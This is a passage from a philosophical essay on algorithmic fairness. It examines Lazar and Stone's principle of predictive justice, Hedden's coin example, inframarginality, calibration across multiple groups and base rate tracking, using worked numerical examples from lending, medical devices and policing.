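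This duty is limited. The doctor may decline to treat the extra patients if doing so would take her whole weekend, and under the amended principle the company may similarly decline to make very expensive improvements. The company should then at least say whom the product works for. Martin and colleagues want manufacturers to give users all their performance data, so that a nurse knows when to distrust a reading. Publishing the data reduces the harm from a poor product, but it doesn't excuse the company from making improvements it could easily make.

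### Why priority and not equal concern?

Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion. A developer might stop treating advantaged people as the norm by caring about everyone equally from now on, without giving disadvantaged groups priority.

But she starts with unequal amounts of data for the two groups. Suppose she has 10,000 hours of recordings of advantaged speakers and 100 hours of disadvantaged speakers, and can collect another 1,000 hours in total. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each group's error rate is 2 divided by the square root of its number of hours.

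| Choice | Error rate, advantaged | Error rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new recordings | 2.00% | 20.0% |
| 500 new hours for each group | 1.95% | 8.2% |
| All 1,000 new hours for the disadvantaged group | 2.00% | 6.0% |

If the developer divides the new hours equally, much of the old imbalance remains. If she spends them all on the disadvantaged group, its error rate falls by another 2.2 points, while advantaged speakers miss an improvement of only 0.05 points. So even a developer who only wants to stop repeating the old pattern has reason to give the disadvantaged group more of her attention.

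This argument for priority gets weaker as the performance gap between groups closes. If an X-ray model already ranks patients equally well in every racial group, its developers are not treating any group's bodies as abnormal, at least by that measure. Read literally, though, the principle still requires them to make easy improvements for disadvantaged groups, even when the model already serves those groups as well as or better than others.

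The remedial ground can explain why. If other institutions have treated a group badly, a slightly better X-ray model is a small part of what society owes that group. But a private company can reject this ground more easily than the others. The literal reading suits a public hospital better, because the hospital belongs to the state that owes the remedy. For a company, the non-participation ground supports a strong duty to reduce gaps that disadvantage its users, and a much weaker duty to go further.

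### Would redistribution do more good?

Many disadvantaged people need money, housing or a doctor more than they need better predictions. Birhane reports the criticism that work on algorithmic fairness can encourage a narrow range of remedies instead of structural reform. Suppose a public health service has $1 million to spend. Spending it on a better model for detecting skin cancer would find 10 more cancers a year among dark-skinned patients, while spending it on free clinics in poor neighbourhoods would find 60 more in the same group.

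The service should open the clinics. Lazar and Stone can agree, since they accept that outcomes matter more than predictive justice. Under the amended principle, the service would also treat no one unjustly by keeping its current model, because giving up the clinics to improve it would be a disproportionate sacrifice.

But developers rarely face this choice. A software company that saves $1 million by neglecting its disadvantaged users will probably not spend the money on opening clinics. The objection then compares an improvement the company could make with a benefit nobody was going to provide.

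Money also can't make up for every inaccurate prediction. If a manufacturer gave each dark-skinned patient $20 instead of fixing its oximeters, a patient with undetected low oxygen would be hardly better off. She can't buy an accurate reading during an emergency, and she doesn't know she needs one.

Sometimes better prediction is itself a way to redistribute. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that greater accuracy can bring "disparate benefit", meaning benefits that go disproportionately to disadvantaged groups. In one of its examples, a lender that can identify low-risk families could offer them lower interest rates.

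A calculation shows both the strength and the limits of this idea. Suppose a lender makes loans of $1,000 to 100 poor families, and 20 of them repay nothing. To break even, the lender must charge all of them 25% interest, so that the 80 who repay return $100,000. A better model divides the families into two groups of 50, with two defaults in one and 18 in the other. The lender can then charge the first group about 4% but must charge the second about 56%.

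Better prediction has helped 50 poor families and hurt 50 others, including 32 who would have repaid. Those 32 families now need help that improving the lender's average accuracy can't guarantee, such as publicly backed loans or enough income not to need a loan.

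## Disparities with an innocent statistical cause

Some performance gaps would remain even if developers neglected no group. A model can make more mistakes about one group than another just because more people in that group fall close to the model's cutoff.

Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In Group 1, half the people have a risk of 0.2 and half 0.8. In Group 2, half have a risk of 0.4 and half 0.6. Each person's score equals their true risk, and an official flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

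| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the feature | 500 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 200 |
| Missed | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 400 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.2 | 200/500 = 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 800/1,000 = 0.8 | 600/1,000 = 0.6 |

This gap arises because the official is right 80% of the time for people whose risk is 0.2 or 0.8, but only 60% of the time for people whose risk is 0.4 or 0.6. The base rates are equal, so the gap doesn't come from the conflict between measures that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved.

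Economists call this effect inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that the most common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern decisions made there. By that standard, an official is fair if she requires the same level of risk before flagging someone from either group. But error rates also depend on how far everyone else's risk is from the threshold, which can differ between groups even when she uses the same threshold for both.

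The problem first came up in research on human decisions, such as whether police discriminate when they search cars. Researchers often compare the share of drivers in each group that police search and the share of those searches that find something illegal. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes an imaginary case in which both comparisons mislead. The police discriminate against "blue" drivers by searching them when their risk of carrying something illegal reaches 25%, but searching "red" drivers only when it reaches 30%. Yet the statistics suggest discrimination against red drivers. One reason is that low-risk blue drivers are easy to recognise, so the police search few of them, which keeps the group's search rate low.

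Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem in the example above. With a threshold of 0.3, the official flags everyone in Group 2, and the group's false positive rate rises to 100%. At 0.7, she flags nobody in Group 2, so she misses all 500 people in it who have the feature. Accuracy for Group 2 falls to 50% either way, while nothing changes for Group 1.

She could still equalize the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 by also flagging 125 people in Group 1 whose risk is only 0.2. About 100 of them lack the feature, so Group 1's false positive rate would rise to 0.4. The change would add a net 75 errors about Group 1 and help nobody in Group 2.

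### Which gaps are avoidable?

In his handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar stresses that only *avoidable* underperformance counts towards predictive injustice. He gives inframarginality as an example of a "genuinely innocent statistical artefact" that mitigates the injustice of a performance gap.

The word "mitigates" fits cases where only part of a disparity is avoidable. If accuracy for Group 2 were 55% and exact scores would raise it to 60%, only five points of the 25-point gap between the groups could be avoided. When the scores are already exact, nothing is wrong under the principle, even if Group 2 is systematically disadvantaged, because no other model could predict better for that group.

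This limit fits Lazar and Stone's reasons for the principle. A developer who gives everyone an exact score hasn't treated one group as normal and the other as an afterthought. Members of Group 2 still suffer more mistakes, but the remedy is to make better decisions about borderline cases, for example by interviewing everyone who scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

The verdict changes if Group 2's scores are middling because its data are poor. Suppose half of Group 2 have a true risk of 0.2 and half have a true risk of 0.8, just like Group 1, but their records indicate the correct risk only two times in three. Out of every 300 people whose records indicate high risk, 200 have a risk of 0.8 and 100 have a risk of 0.2. On average, 160 of the 200 and 20 of the 100 have the feature, which makes 180 in total, so a calibrated model gives all 300 a score of 0.6. By the same reasoning, it gives everyone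 whose record indicates low risk a score of 0.4.

Every number in the table stays the same, but now half of the 400 errors about Group 2 are avoidable, because the model would make only 200 if it had records as good as Group 1's. If Group 2 is disadvantaged and the model's makers could reasonably have obtained those records, the model violates the principle.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains that informative data generally push scores towards zero and one, while uninformative data leave them bunched around the group's base rate. So an auditor who sees bunched scores can't tell from the predictions and outcomes alone whether the people are hard to predict or the developer knows too little about them. She could collect better records for a few hundred members of Group 2. If the new records split the people who scored 0.6 into some near 0.8 and others near 0.2, the gap was at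 least partly avoidable. If they don't, she has some evidence that the gap was innocent, though a different kind of record might still have separated them.

If "avoidable" means avoidable with reasonable effort, as suggested earlier, a gap of this kind can be innocent even though an all-knowing observer could remove it. That would answer a sceptic who says no such gap is innocent. The sceptic's reason might be that a defendant's risk is 0.6 only because we know so little about her, and such an observer would give her a score of zero or one. Even an unavoidable gap can have an unjust origin. For example, innocent drivers from a minority may look as nervous as guilty ones because they expect the police to mistreat them.

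### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden uses inframarginality to argue that most statistical criteria of fairness are mistaken. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines a collection of coins, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person gets a random coin and goes to one of two rooms, also at random. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

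Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the results match the labels exactly, so nine of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads, and each room has ten heads in total.

| Criterion: this should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
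| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Negative predictive value (share of tails predictions that are correct) | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
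| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The predictor violates all ten criteria in the table. It satisfies only an eleventh, calibration within groups, because in each room a share x of the coins with score x land heads. The violations are again due to inframarginality, since all the coins with scores near the cutoff are in Room B.

Hedden then argues as follows:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
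2. The label reader is perfectly fair.
3. The label reader violates every criterion on the list except calibration.
4. So no criterion on the list except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Hedden defends well. The predictor ignores people's rooms and uses the one piece of information that plainly matters, which is unrelated to their room. It is also the best possible predictor. Hedden's question is whether it treats anyone unfairly because of their room, and it is hard to see how it could.

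One might object that the predictor can't be unfair because nothing depends on its predictions. Hedden replies that anyone who says this already grants his point that the predictor is fair. One could still insist that the criteria become necessary once officials act on the predictions, but he thinks it more natural to say that the decisions are then unfair. He adds that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without treating anyone differently because of their room.

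In a second version, Hedden replaces the coins with real behaviour, such as repaying a loan. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, but some people have features that predict default because society has treated them unfairly. If we divide everyone between two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms. Hedden says there may be unfairness somewhere in this system, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly on account of their room.

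The example doesn't rule out that calibration is necessary, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is. His separate argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

### What Lazar and Stone reply

Lazar and Stone agree that the label reader does nothing wrong. Lazar's handout gives three reasons: an innocent statistical artefact fully explains the gap, neither room suffers from systematic background injustice, and nothing is at stake.

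Either of the first two reasons is enough to exclude Hedden's example from the principle as worded. Nobody could improve the predictor for Room B, and Room B isn't a systematically disadvantaged group. So the example isn't a counterexample to the principle, though it refutes a principle that demands equal performance everywhere.

The handout next changes the example. Suppose people stay in their rooms for 100 rounds, each room gets the same mix of coins every time, and anyone whose result the predictor gets wrong pays $10. On average, someone in Room A loses $200 and someone in Room B loses $400. Lazar thinks that repetition with benefits and burdens already makes the case seem more unfair. He then adds background injustice by supposing that everyone in Room B belongs to a minority that the organisers have mistreated for years.

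He is surely right that something is now unfair, but it isn't clear that the *predictions* are. Hedden could blame the organisers for always giving Room B the harder coins and for charging people for mistakes they can't prevent. Under the principle, too, the predictions would not be unjust, because the label reader is still the best predictor available for Room B. The predictions themselves would be unjust only if the gap were avoidable. Suppose the organisers tested Room A's coins carefully but only glanced at Room B's, so that coins with true chances of 0.2 and 0.8 got labels of 0.4 and 0.6. Lazar and Stone could then object to the predictions as well as the penalties.

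Hedden's second version, with background unfairness, doesn't cover this case. He assigns people to rooms at random, so the unfairness in their lives is unrelated to their rooms. Lazar and Stone are concerned with groups such as racial minorities, whose members suffer injustice because they belong to the group.

Lazar also criticises the use of abstract examples, which sometimes leave out the features that cause injustice. Philosophers then assume that they can add these features back one at a time, when in fact how much one feature matters can depend on the others. If a party game required everyone in Room B to use the back door, nobody would have a serious complaint. The same rule for Black customers in a segregated town would be a grave injustice, even though using a back door is harmless in itself.

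Finally, he argues that situated norms are still norms of justice. During a drought, for example, someone who fills a swimming pool while the neighbours ration their drinking water treats them unjustly. The duty to save water is real, even though filling the pool in a wet year would not be wrong.

### Does this refute Hedden?

Hedden asks whether fairness always requires certain statistics to be equal, and a single fair exception is enough to answer no. Lazar and Stone accept the exception, but they are mostly asking a different question, about what justice requires of people who build models in an unjust society.

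Hedden accepts much of what Lazar and Stone say about real societies. He notes that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and influences the features that algorithms use. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. He also thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because its use harms a disadvantaged group.

They differ more over where to look for the injustice. Hedden compares predictive algorithms to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but burdens poor drivers most. He would rather keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than complicate it with exemptions, because one policy doesn't have to solve every problem. Similarly, he would often leave a fair algorithm alone and change how officials use it or how society treats the group. He admits that this may be politically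 impossible, and that a company selling an algorithm can't change the tax code.

That is good advice when the gap has an innocent statistical cause, but not when the developer has neglected a group. Cutting poor people's taxes wouldn't correct the errors of a model built on too little information about them. In the example of Group 2's poor records, the scores are calibrated, but the fault still lies in the model.

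Hedden could accept this conclusion, since he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness and allows for conditions that aren't statistical criteria. Lazar and Stone's principle could be one of them. It isn't a statistical criterion in his sense, because checking it requires knowing what other models the developer could have built, as well as comparing predictions with outcomes.

The contrast between abstract and situated norms is therefore less deep than it looks. We could rewrite the principle to apply in every possible world: if a society systematically disadvantages a group, a model there is just only if it has no avoidable shortfall of the relevant kind for that group. Hedden's two rooms satisfy this rule trivially. An imaginary case could refute it only if the case included a disadvantaged group and an improvement that someone could have made.

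### People are not coins

Another reply, *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), attacks the comparison between coins and people. We can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin 1,000 times. But we can't release a defendant 1,000 times to see how often she reoffends, so tools such as COMPAS estimate her risk from what happened with people who resemble her.

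Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They imagine an insurer that could set a driver's premium with either of two models. One uses only her own driving record, while the other also uses data about people of her age and sex. The second model seems to charge her for what other people did. Many philosophers think we should treat people as individuals, and predicting someone's behaviour from other people's behaviour arguably fails to do so.

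This duty isn't absolute. A doctor in an emergency may rely on statistics about a patient's racial group if that makes the patient more likely to survive. But Viganò and colleagues argue that such predictions need a justification, which may partly be that the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Some criterion on Hedden's list, such as equal error rates, might then be necessary for predictions that use other people's data, even though it isn't necessary for predictions about coins. In *People are not coins* (2023), a summary of the paper, Hertweck says that they don't dispute the correctness of Hedden's argument, only its relevance to people who build machine-learning systems.

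Lazar and Stone are right that an exception of one kind doesn't settle what fairness requires in cases of another kind. But Hedden's second version seems to meet their objection, because it allows any algorithm that predicts behaviour such as reoffending, including one trained on thousands of other people. If we divide the defendants between two rooms at random, the error rates can differ between the rooms without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room.

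Viganò and colleagues could answer that random rooms aren't the kind of group that needs protection. That is reasonable, but it depends on which groups matter in society and no longer on where the data came from, so it brings their position close to Lazar and Stone's.

Predictions from a person's own data can probably be unjust too. A fingerprint lock learns to recognise its owner from her finger alone. Suppose it often fails for manual workers because their work wears down the ridges on their fingertips, and a slightly better sensor would fix the problem. The lock's makers have neglected these workers, even though nobody has judged the workers by what other people did. Lazar and Stone's principle covers predictions from a person's own data as well as predictions from other people's.

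### One score, many groups

Hedden does not reject calibration as a criterion of fairness, because he thinks calibrated scores mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that they don't, because real people belong to many groups at once.

She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups. The table shows the share of each group who turn out to have the feature.

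| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, since a score of 8 means an 80% probability for both Black and white people. They are also calibrated by age, but not by gender, since an 8 means 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, who is white, female and 20, has a score of 8. Her probability is 80% given only her race or only her age, 67.5% given only her gender, and 70% given all three.

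This is an old puzzle in probability theory called the reference class problem. To give Emily a probability, we have to choose which group's statistics to apply to her. Anyone who infers from calibration by race that her 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 assumes without argument that race is the right choice for both. If race were the right choice, learning someone's age, sex or health could never be a reason to revise the probability.

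Calibration for more groups would help, but Stewart proved that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. Hu adds a dilemma. If we don't know the right group for each person, we can't be sure that calibration makes the scores comparable. If we have a general way to find that group, we can look up each person's probability directly and don't need the assurance that calibration offers. She thinks philosophers have missed the problem partly because the people in their examples have only one characteristic, such as being in Room A.

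COMPAS has the same problem in practice. It is roughly calibrated by race, as Chouldechova found, but not by sex. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, fewer than half of women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men to avoid this.

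If women count as systematically disadvantaged, ignoring sex here is wrong according to the principle, because the developers could improve the predictions for women by using a fact that is easy to record. The predictions for men would get better too. Hedden would probably also support using sex. In a variation on his example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in Room A have a 0.1 chance of landing heads and all those in Room B have a 0.3 chance. The scores can be calibrated for both rooms only if the predictor uses room membership. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, he is inclined to give up blindness.

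Hu claims only that this popular argument for calibration fails, not that calibration is worthless. Lippert-Rasmussen goes further in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He points out that we don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't assume that scores mean the same thing for everyone, so it avoids the fallacy that Hu describes. It chooses groups by their place in an unjust society, not by how much they reveal about Emily's probability. But Hu also objects that it is "cold comfort" to tell someone that an algorithm treats her group well on average, and this criticism does apply to the principle. Suppose a new model is right about 50 more Black women than the old one but newly wrong about ten other Black women. The principle may require switching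 to the new model, but those ten women could reasonably say that the improvement was no use to them.

Any standard for groups has this limit. Hu herself allows that an algorithm may serve someone badly *because* they belong to a minority, for instance when the minority is small and the model has learned only the majority's patterns. She says this conclusion requires social and technical facts beyond the statistics. Lazar and Stone ask for the same kind of facts.

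### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed another abstract criterion, base rate tracking, which isn't on Hedden's list. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 40% of men and 25% of women reoffend, men's average score should be 0.15 higher than women's.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, divides this into two demands. The scores must not differ by more than the base rates do, so that an algorithm can't exaggerate a real difference. They also must not differ by less, because he thinks it would be plainly unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if women in fact reoffend much less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions the second demand with the example of airports, where fairness seems to require screening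 everyone's bags in the same way even though some passengers pose a greater risk.

Hedden's coins satisfy base rate tracking, since the average score and the share of heads are both 0.5 in each room. Any model that is fully calibrated within groups also satisfies it, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. COMPAS satisfies only the looser version of calibration, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports significant departures from base rate tracking between ethnic groups.

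A very inaccurate model can easily satisfy the criterion. If a developer gave a score of 0.2 to everyone in Group 1 whose risk is 0.8, and 0.8 to everyone whose risk is 0.2, the group's average score would still be 0.5. Eva presents base rate tracking only as a necessary condition, so he can reject such a model on other grounds. But we can't tell from the averages alone whether a model predicts poorly for a group.

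His own example against calibration, which Hu discusses, illustrates the difficulty. An algorithm scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are the same size:

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores aren't calibrated by age, because young drivers are riskier than old ones among those scored 5% and less risky among those scored 10%. But the two errors cancel out, since young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to both.

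Hu doubts this. Credit ratings distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones among the old but not among the young. She suspects that the algorithm seems fair only because no other data is available in the example, whereas a real insurer would have plenty. Her complaint is close to Lazar and Stone's. If young drivers were systematically disadvantaged, and the insurer could easily use their driving records, the algorithm would be unjust under the principle even though the averages match.

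## Disparities caused by injustice, and the power of those who use the model

Many performance gaps have more objectionable causes than the one between Hedden's two rooms. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* claims that the injustice of an avoidable gap is worse the more objectionable its cause, and also worse, other things being equal, when a powerful organisation endorses the model. The cause and the organisation's power affect how much a violation of the principle matters, but not whether a model violates it.

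### The cause of a gap

Lazar's example is software that monitors students during exams and works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Suppose three companies sell such software. Each product reports a student for cheating when it can't detect her face, and each wrongly reports 1% of light-skinned students and 6% of dark-skinned ones. At Company X, a disk failure destroyed most of the recordings of dark-skinned volunteers, and nobody noticed. At Company Y, engineers relied on standard webcams whose settings suit light skin and never thought to test the software on people with darker skin. At Company Z, a manager knew about the gap and decided that dark-skinned students weren't worth the expense of closing it.

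If all three companies could easily close the gap, their products all violate the principle by the same margin. On Lazar's view, Company Z's product is still the most unjust and Company X's the least.

The ranking follows from Lazar and Stone's reasons for the principle, though a student who gets a false report may not care which company made the software. By treating light skin as normal, Company Y takes part in a habit that helps to sustain injustice. Company Z does so knowingly. Company X has the excuse that its disk could just as easily have lost the recordings of light-skinned volunteers, but its managers lose this excuse if they learn of the gap and leave it open.

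An injustice can be serious even if no one deserves much blame. The engineers at Company Y didn't design the webcams, and they may be only slightly at fault for a gap that camera makers, software companies and universities produced together.

The cause of a disparity can also be hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research that traced facial recognition's worse results for women to training photographs of celebrities. Famous women tend to wear more make-up than other women, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was female, which made it less accurate for everyone else. One critic might call this an oversight, while another might blame unjust beauty standards that put more pressure on women than on men. If Lazar is right, these critics also disagree about how unjust the software is.

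### The same gap in two societies

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti describe two societies in which the same model has the same performance gap, but the disadvantaged group suffers more in one than in the other. Their example concerns background injustice, not the cause of the gap. These can vary separately, since a disk failure can produce a gap in a deeply unjust society and a bigoted manager can produce one in a fairly just society.

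The same gap in performance is worse where background injustice is deeper, perhaps because mistakes do more harm there. A student whose family has savings can hire a lawyer and appeal against a false report of cheating, while a student from a poorer group may lose her university place. This explanation is plausible, but it places the additional wrong in the consequences of predictions, and Lazar and Stone think people can criticise predictions apart from their consequences. Their own grounds suggest instead that if treating one group as normal helps to sustain a worse injustice, taking part in it is a more serious wrong.

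Loi and colleagues also accept a version of Lazar's claim about causes. They think a gap matters more morally, and the obligation to reduce it is stronger, if it results from structural injustice, such as decades of disinvestment in a neighbourhood, than if it results from a morally neutral factor, such as a difference in lifestyle.

### Why power matters

Lazar contrasts a state with an individual, and a big technology company with a small contractor. He writes that "acquiescence to injustice matters more the greater one's social power".

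Lazar seems to mean that power matters even when the number of mistakes is the same. Powerful organisations also usually affect more people, but that is a difference in outcomes. If a national exam board uses Company Y's software on 50,000 dark-skinned candidates, the five-point gap means 2,500 additional false reports, while a private tutor who uses it on 20 dark-skinned pupils can expect one additional false report.

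There are good reasons to agree. Unlike the tutor's pupils, the board's candidates can't go elsewhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a similar point, reported in the encyclopedia, about a woman called Jamila. By chance, a bank's records contain several Jamilas who defaulted on loans, so its model treats the name as a sign of risk. Creel and Hellman don't think this arbitrariness is a moral problem in itself. It can become one if every lender buys the same model or trains on the same records, because Jamila then can't borrow from anyone.

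Powerful organisations also influence what other people regard as acceptable. Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that when someone adapts to an unjust pattern and profits from it, others may reasonably conclude that they accept it. Victims have more reason to draw this conclusion if they already suspect that powerful people don't take the injustice seriously.

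Power can also affect whether a model is unjust, at least under the amended principle. An improvement that would bankrupt a contractor may cost a large company very little, so the same model can be unjust when the company sells it but not when the contractor does. If both violate the principle, a critic who calls the company's violation worse should point to the company's influence or hold over people, since she already considered its budget when judging that it violated the principle.

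### When injustice makes a gap unavoidable

Lazar holds that a performance gap is less unjust if it results from an innocent statistical artefact, and that training a model on an unjust past makes the gap more unjust. These claims are hard to apply together when injustice has changed the facts that an accurate model predicts.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 0.5. It scores 1,000 people from an advantaged group and 1,000 from a disadvantaged one, and every score equals the person's true risk.

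| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of 0.2 | 900 | 500 |
| People with a risk of 0.6 | 100 | 500 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 300 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted, will default | 180 | 100 |
| Accepted, will repay | 720 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40/760 = 5% | 200/600 = 33% |
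| Accuracy | 78% | 70% |

Without discrimination, the two columns would be the same. Low wages and a lack of savings have moved 400 people in the disadvantaged group from a risk of 0.2 to a risk of 0.6. As a result, the lender refuses five times as many people who would have repaid in the disadvantaged group as in the other group.

Nobody could make these scores more accurate. The base rates are 24% and 40%, and Chouldechova proved that a tool with equal positive predictive values can't equalize both error rates when base rates differ. The gap is therefore both a statistical artefact and a product of injustice.

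A defender of the principle can say that an unjust cause makes an avoidable gap worse but can't turn an unavoidable one into a predictive injustice. On this view, the model satisfies the principle, and the wrong lies in the discrimination that made people poor, and perhaps in the lender's cut-off. This fits the handout best, because Lazar calls avoidability the key point. But it means that some of the disparities that trouble people most don't violate the principle. It also means that the 200 people who would have repaid have no complaint about the model, although they would probably have had loans in a just society.

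A critic might answer that no artefact is "genuinely innocent" if injustice produced it. She could then call the model unjust even though it satisfies the principle, because the principle gives only a necessary condition for justice. But the lender's engineers could avoid this injustice only by making no predictions or by narrowing the gap with worse ones. Almost every model of income, health or crime in an unequal society would also be unjust, so calling a model unjust would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

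Someone could also object that the gap *was* avoidable, since the state could have prevented the discrimination. This objection has some force when the state itself runs the model. A government that refused to invest in a district for decades can't treat the district's high risk scores as unavoidable. But most developers couldn't have prevented the discrimination, and Lazar assigns responsibility for predictive justice to the people who design and deploy models.

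Part of the gap may be avoidable. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data record. Reviews by sexist managers who underrate women's work are inaccurate, while low test scores may accurately reflect the weaker skills of pupils from underfunded schools. Better data can correct the inaccuracies, so a developer who could get such data and doesn't may violate the principle.

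Even accurate records may not be good enough. Reliable poor people have difficulty proving that they are reliable because they share so many features with people who aren't. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Suppose the lender's 0.6 was only an average, and rent records divide the 500 people into 250 with a risk of 0.3 and 250 with a risk of 0.9. The lender would then refuse 25 disadvantaged people who would have repaid, instead of 200. Accuracy for the group would rise from 70% to 80%.

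The best answer combines this investigation with the defender's rule. Avoidability determines whether a gap is a predictive injustice, and the cause determines how serious it is, but a gap may be avoidable even if the existing records can't reduce it. If no better records exist, the model does not violate the principle, and any remaining objection must rest on other grounds.

### Crime records and cameras

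Loi and colleagues think that there is a moral difference between two systems for deciding where to send police, and that the principle can't explain it. One uses records of past crime to predict where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area.

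Violent crime is more common in many minority neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues cite some estimates that put the average rate in Black neighbourhoods in the United States at five times the rate in white ones. They attribute the difference to segregation, disinvestment and the poverty that followed. Both systems therefore send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents face a higher risk of needless stops, arrests and police violence. Yet the crime-record system seems less fair. Loi and colleagues don't claim that cameras are better overall, because cameras may be worse for privacy or lack the community's consent.

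The crime-record system may seem worse because it makes more mistakes. To rule this out, Loi and colleagues imagine that the city raises the evidence required to send patrols based on crime records until both systems have the same false positive rate. They think the crime-record system would still seem worse.

They also reject the idea that predicting crime disrespects people's ability to choose. The system makes predictions about places, not individuals. Many people would be less troubled by a risk tool that measured stress hormones than by one that used income and postcode, even though nobody chooses their hormone levels. It is also not always wrong to send police before a crime happens, as cities reasonably do for festivals and large protests.

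Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't help either, according to Loi and colleagues. Deeper background injustice can make one gap worse than another, but both systems operate in the same unjust society.

### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

Their own explanation relies on the test mentioned earlier, which camera footage passes and many crime records fail. It has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
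2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without it, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

Here is how the test applies to some of their examples:

| Evidence | Prediction | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated district | More crime there | Segregation and disinvestment keep the district poor | Fails |
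| Past crime at a busy station | More crime there | Crowds distract people and hide thieves | Passes |
| A gene variant | A drug will work less well | The body processes the drug differently | Passes |
| Type 2 diabetes | A drug will work less well | The disease weakens the drug's effect | Passes |
| Unstable housing | A drug will work less well | Patients miss appointments or can't store the drug | Fails |

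Injustice makes diabetes more common in some groups, for instance by limiting their access to healthy food and preventive care. But if diabetes weakens a drug, it would do so in a just society too, so evidence of diabetes passes the test. A hospital that ignored this evidence would give a scarce drug to patients it is less likely to help. Unstable housing is different because the drug would work normally if the hospital helped patients take it.

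Evidence that fails can still support helpful measures, such as preventive care for a community that unjust conditions put at higher risk of diabetes.

One difficulty is that nobody can observe the just society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence about what it would be like is enough. In that society, eyewitnesses would surely still be able to report what they saw, while postcodes would probably be much less useful for predicting who repays a loan.

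Another difficulty is that some evidence would lose only part of its value in a just society. Suppose a recent burglary now raises the chance of another one nearby from 1% to 5%, but would raise it only to 2% in a just society. The burglary would still be informative there, so this evidence seems to pass, even though most of its present value depends on injustice. Loi and colleagues count crime records as failing when their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, but very little evidence about social life would pass by that standard. It would be better to ask how much of the value would disappear, and to be more cautious the larger that share is.

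The test also gives an uncomfortable result for the lender, which could refuse exactly the same 500 disadvantaged people whether it predicts default from postcodes or from savings. The postcode evidence probably fails the test. The savings evidence probably passes, because people with no savings would find it harder to repay a loan in any society. Savings are like diabetes in that injustice affects who has them but not why they matter. So when the evidence passes, the test does no more for the 200 people who would have repaid than Lazar and Stone's principle does.

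### Can the principle separate the two systems?

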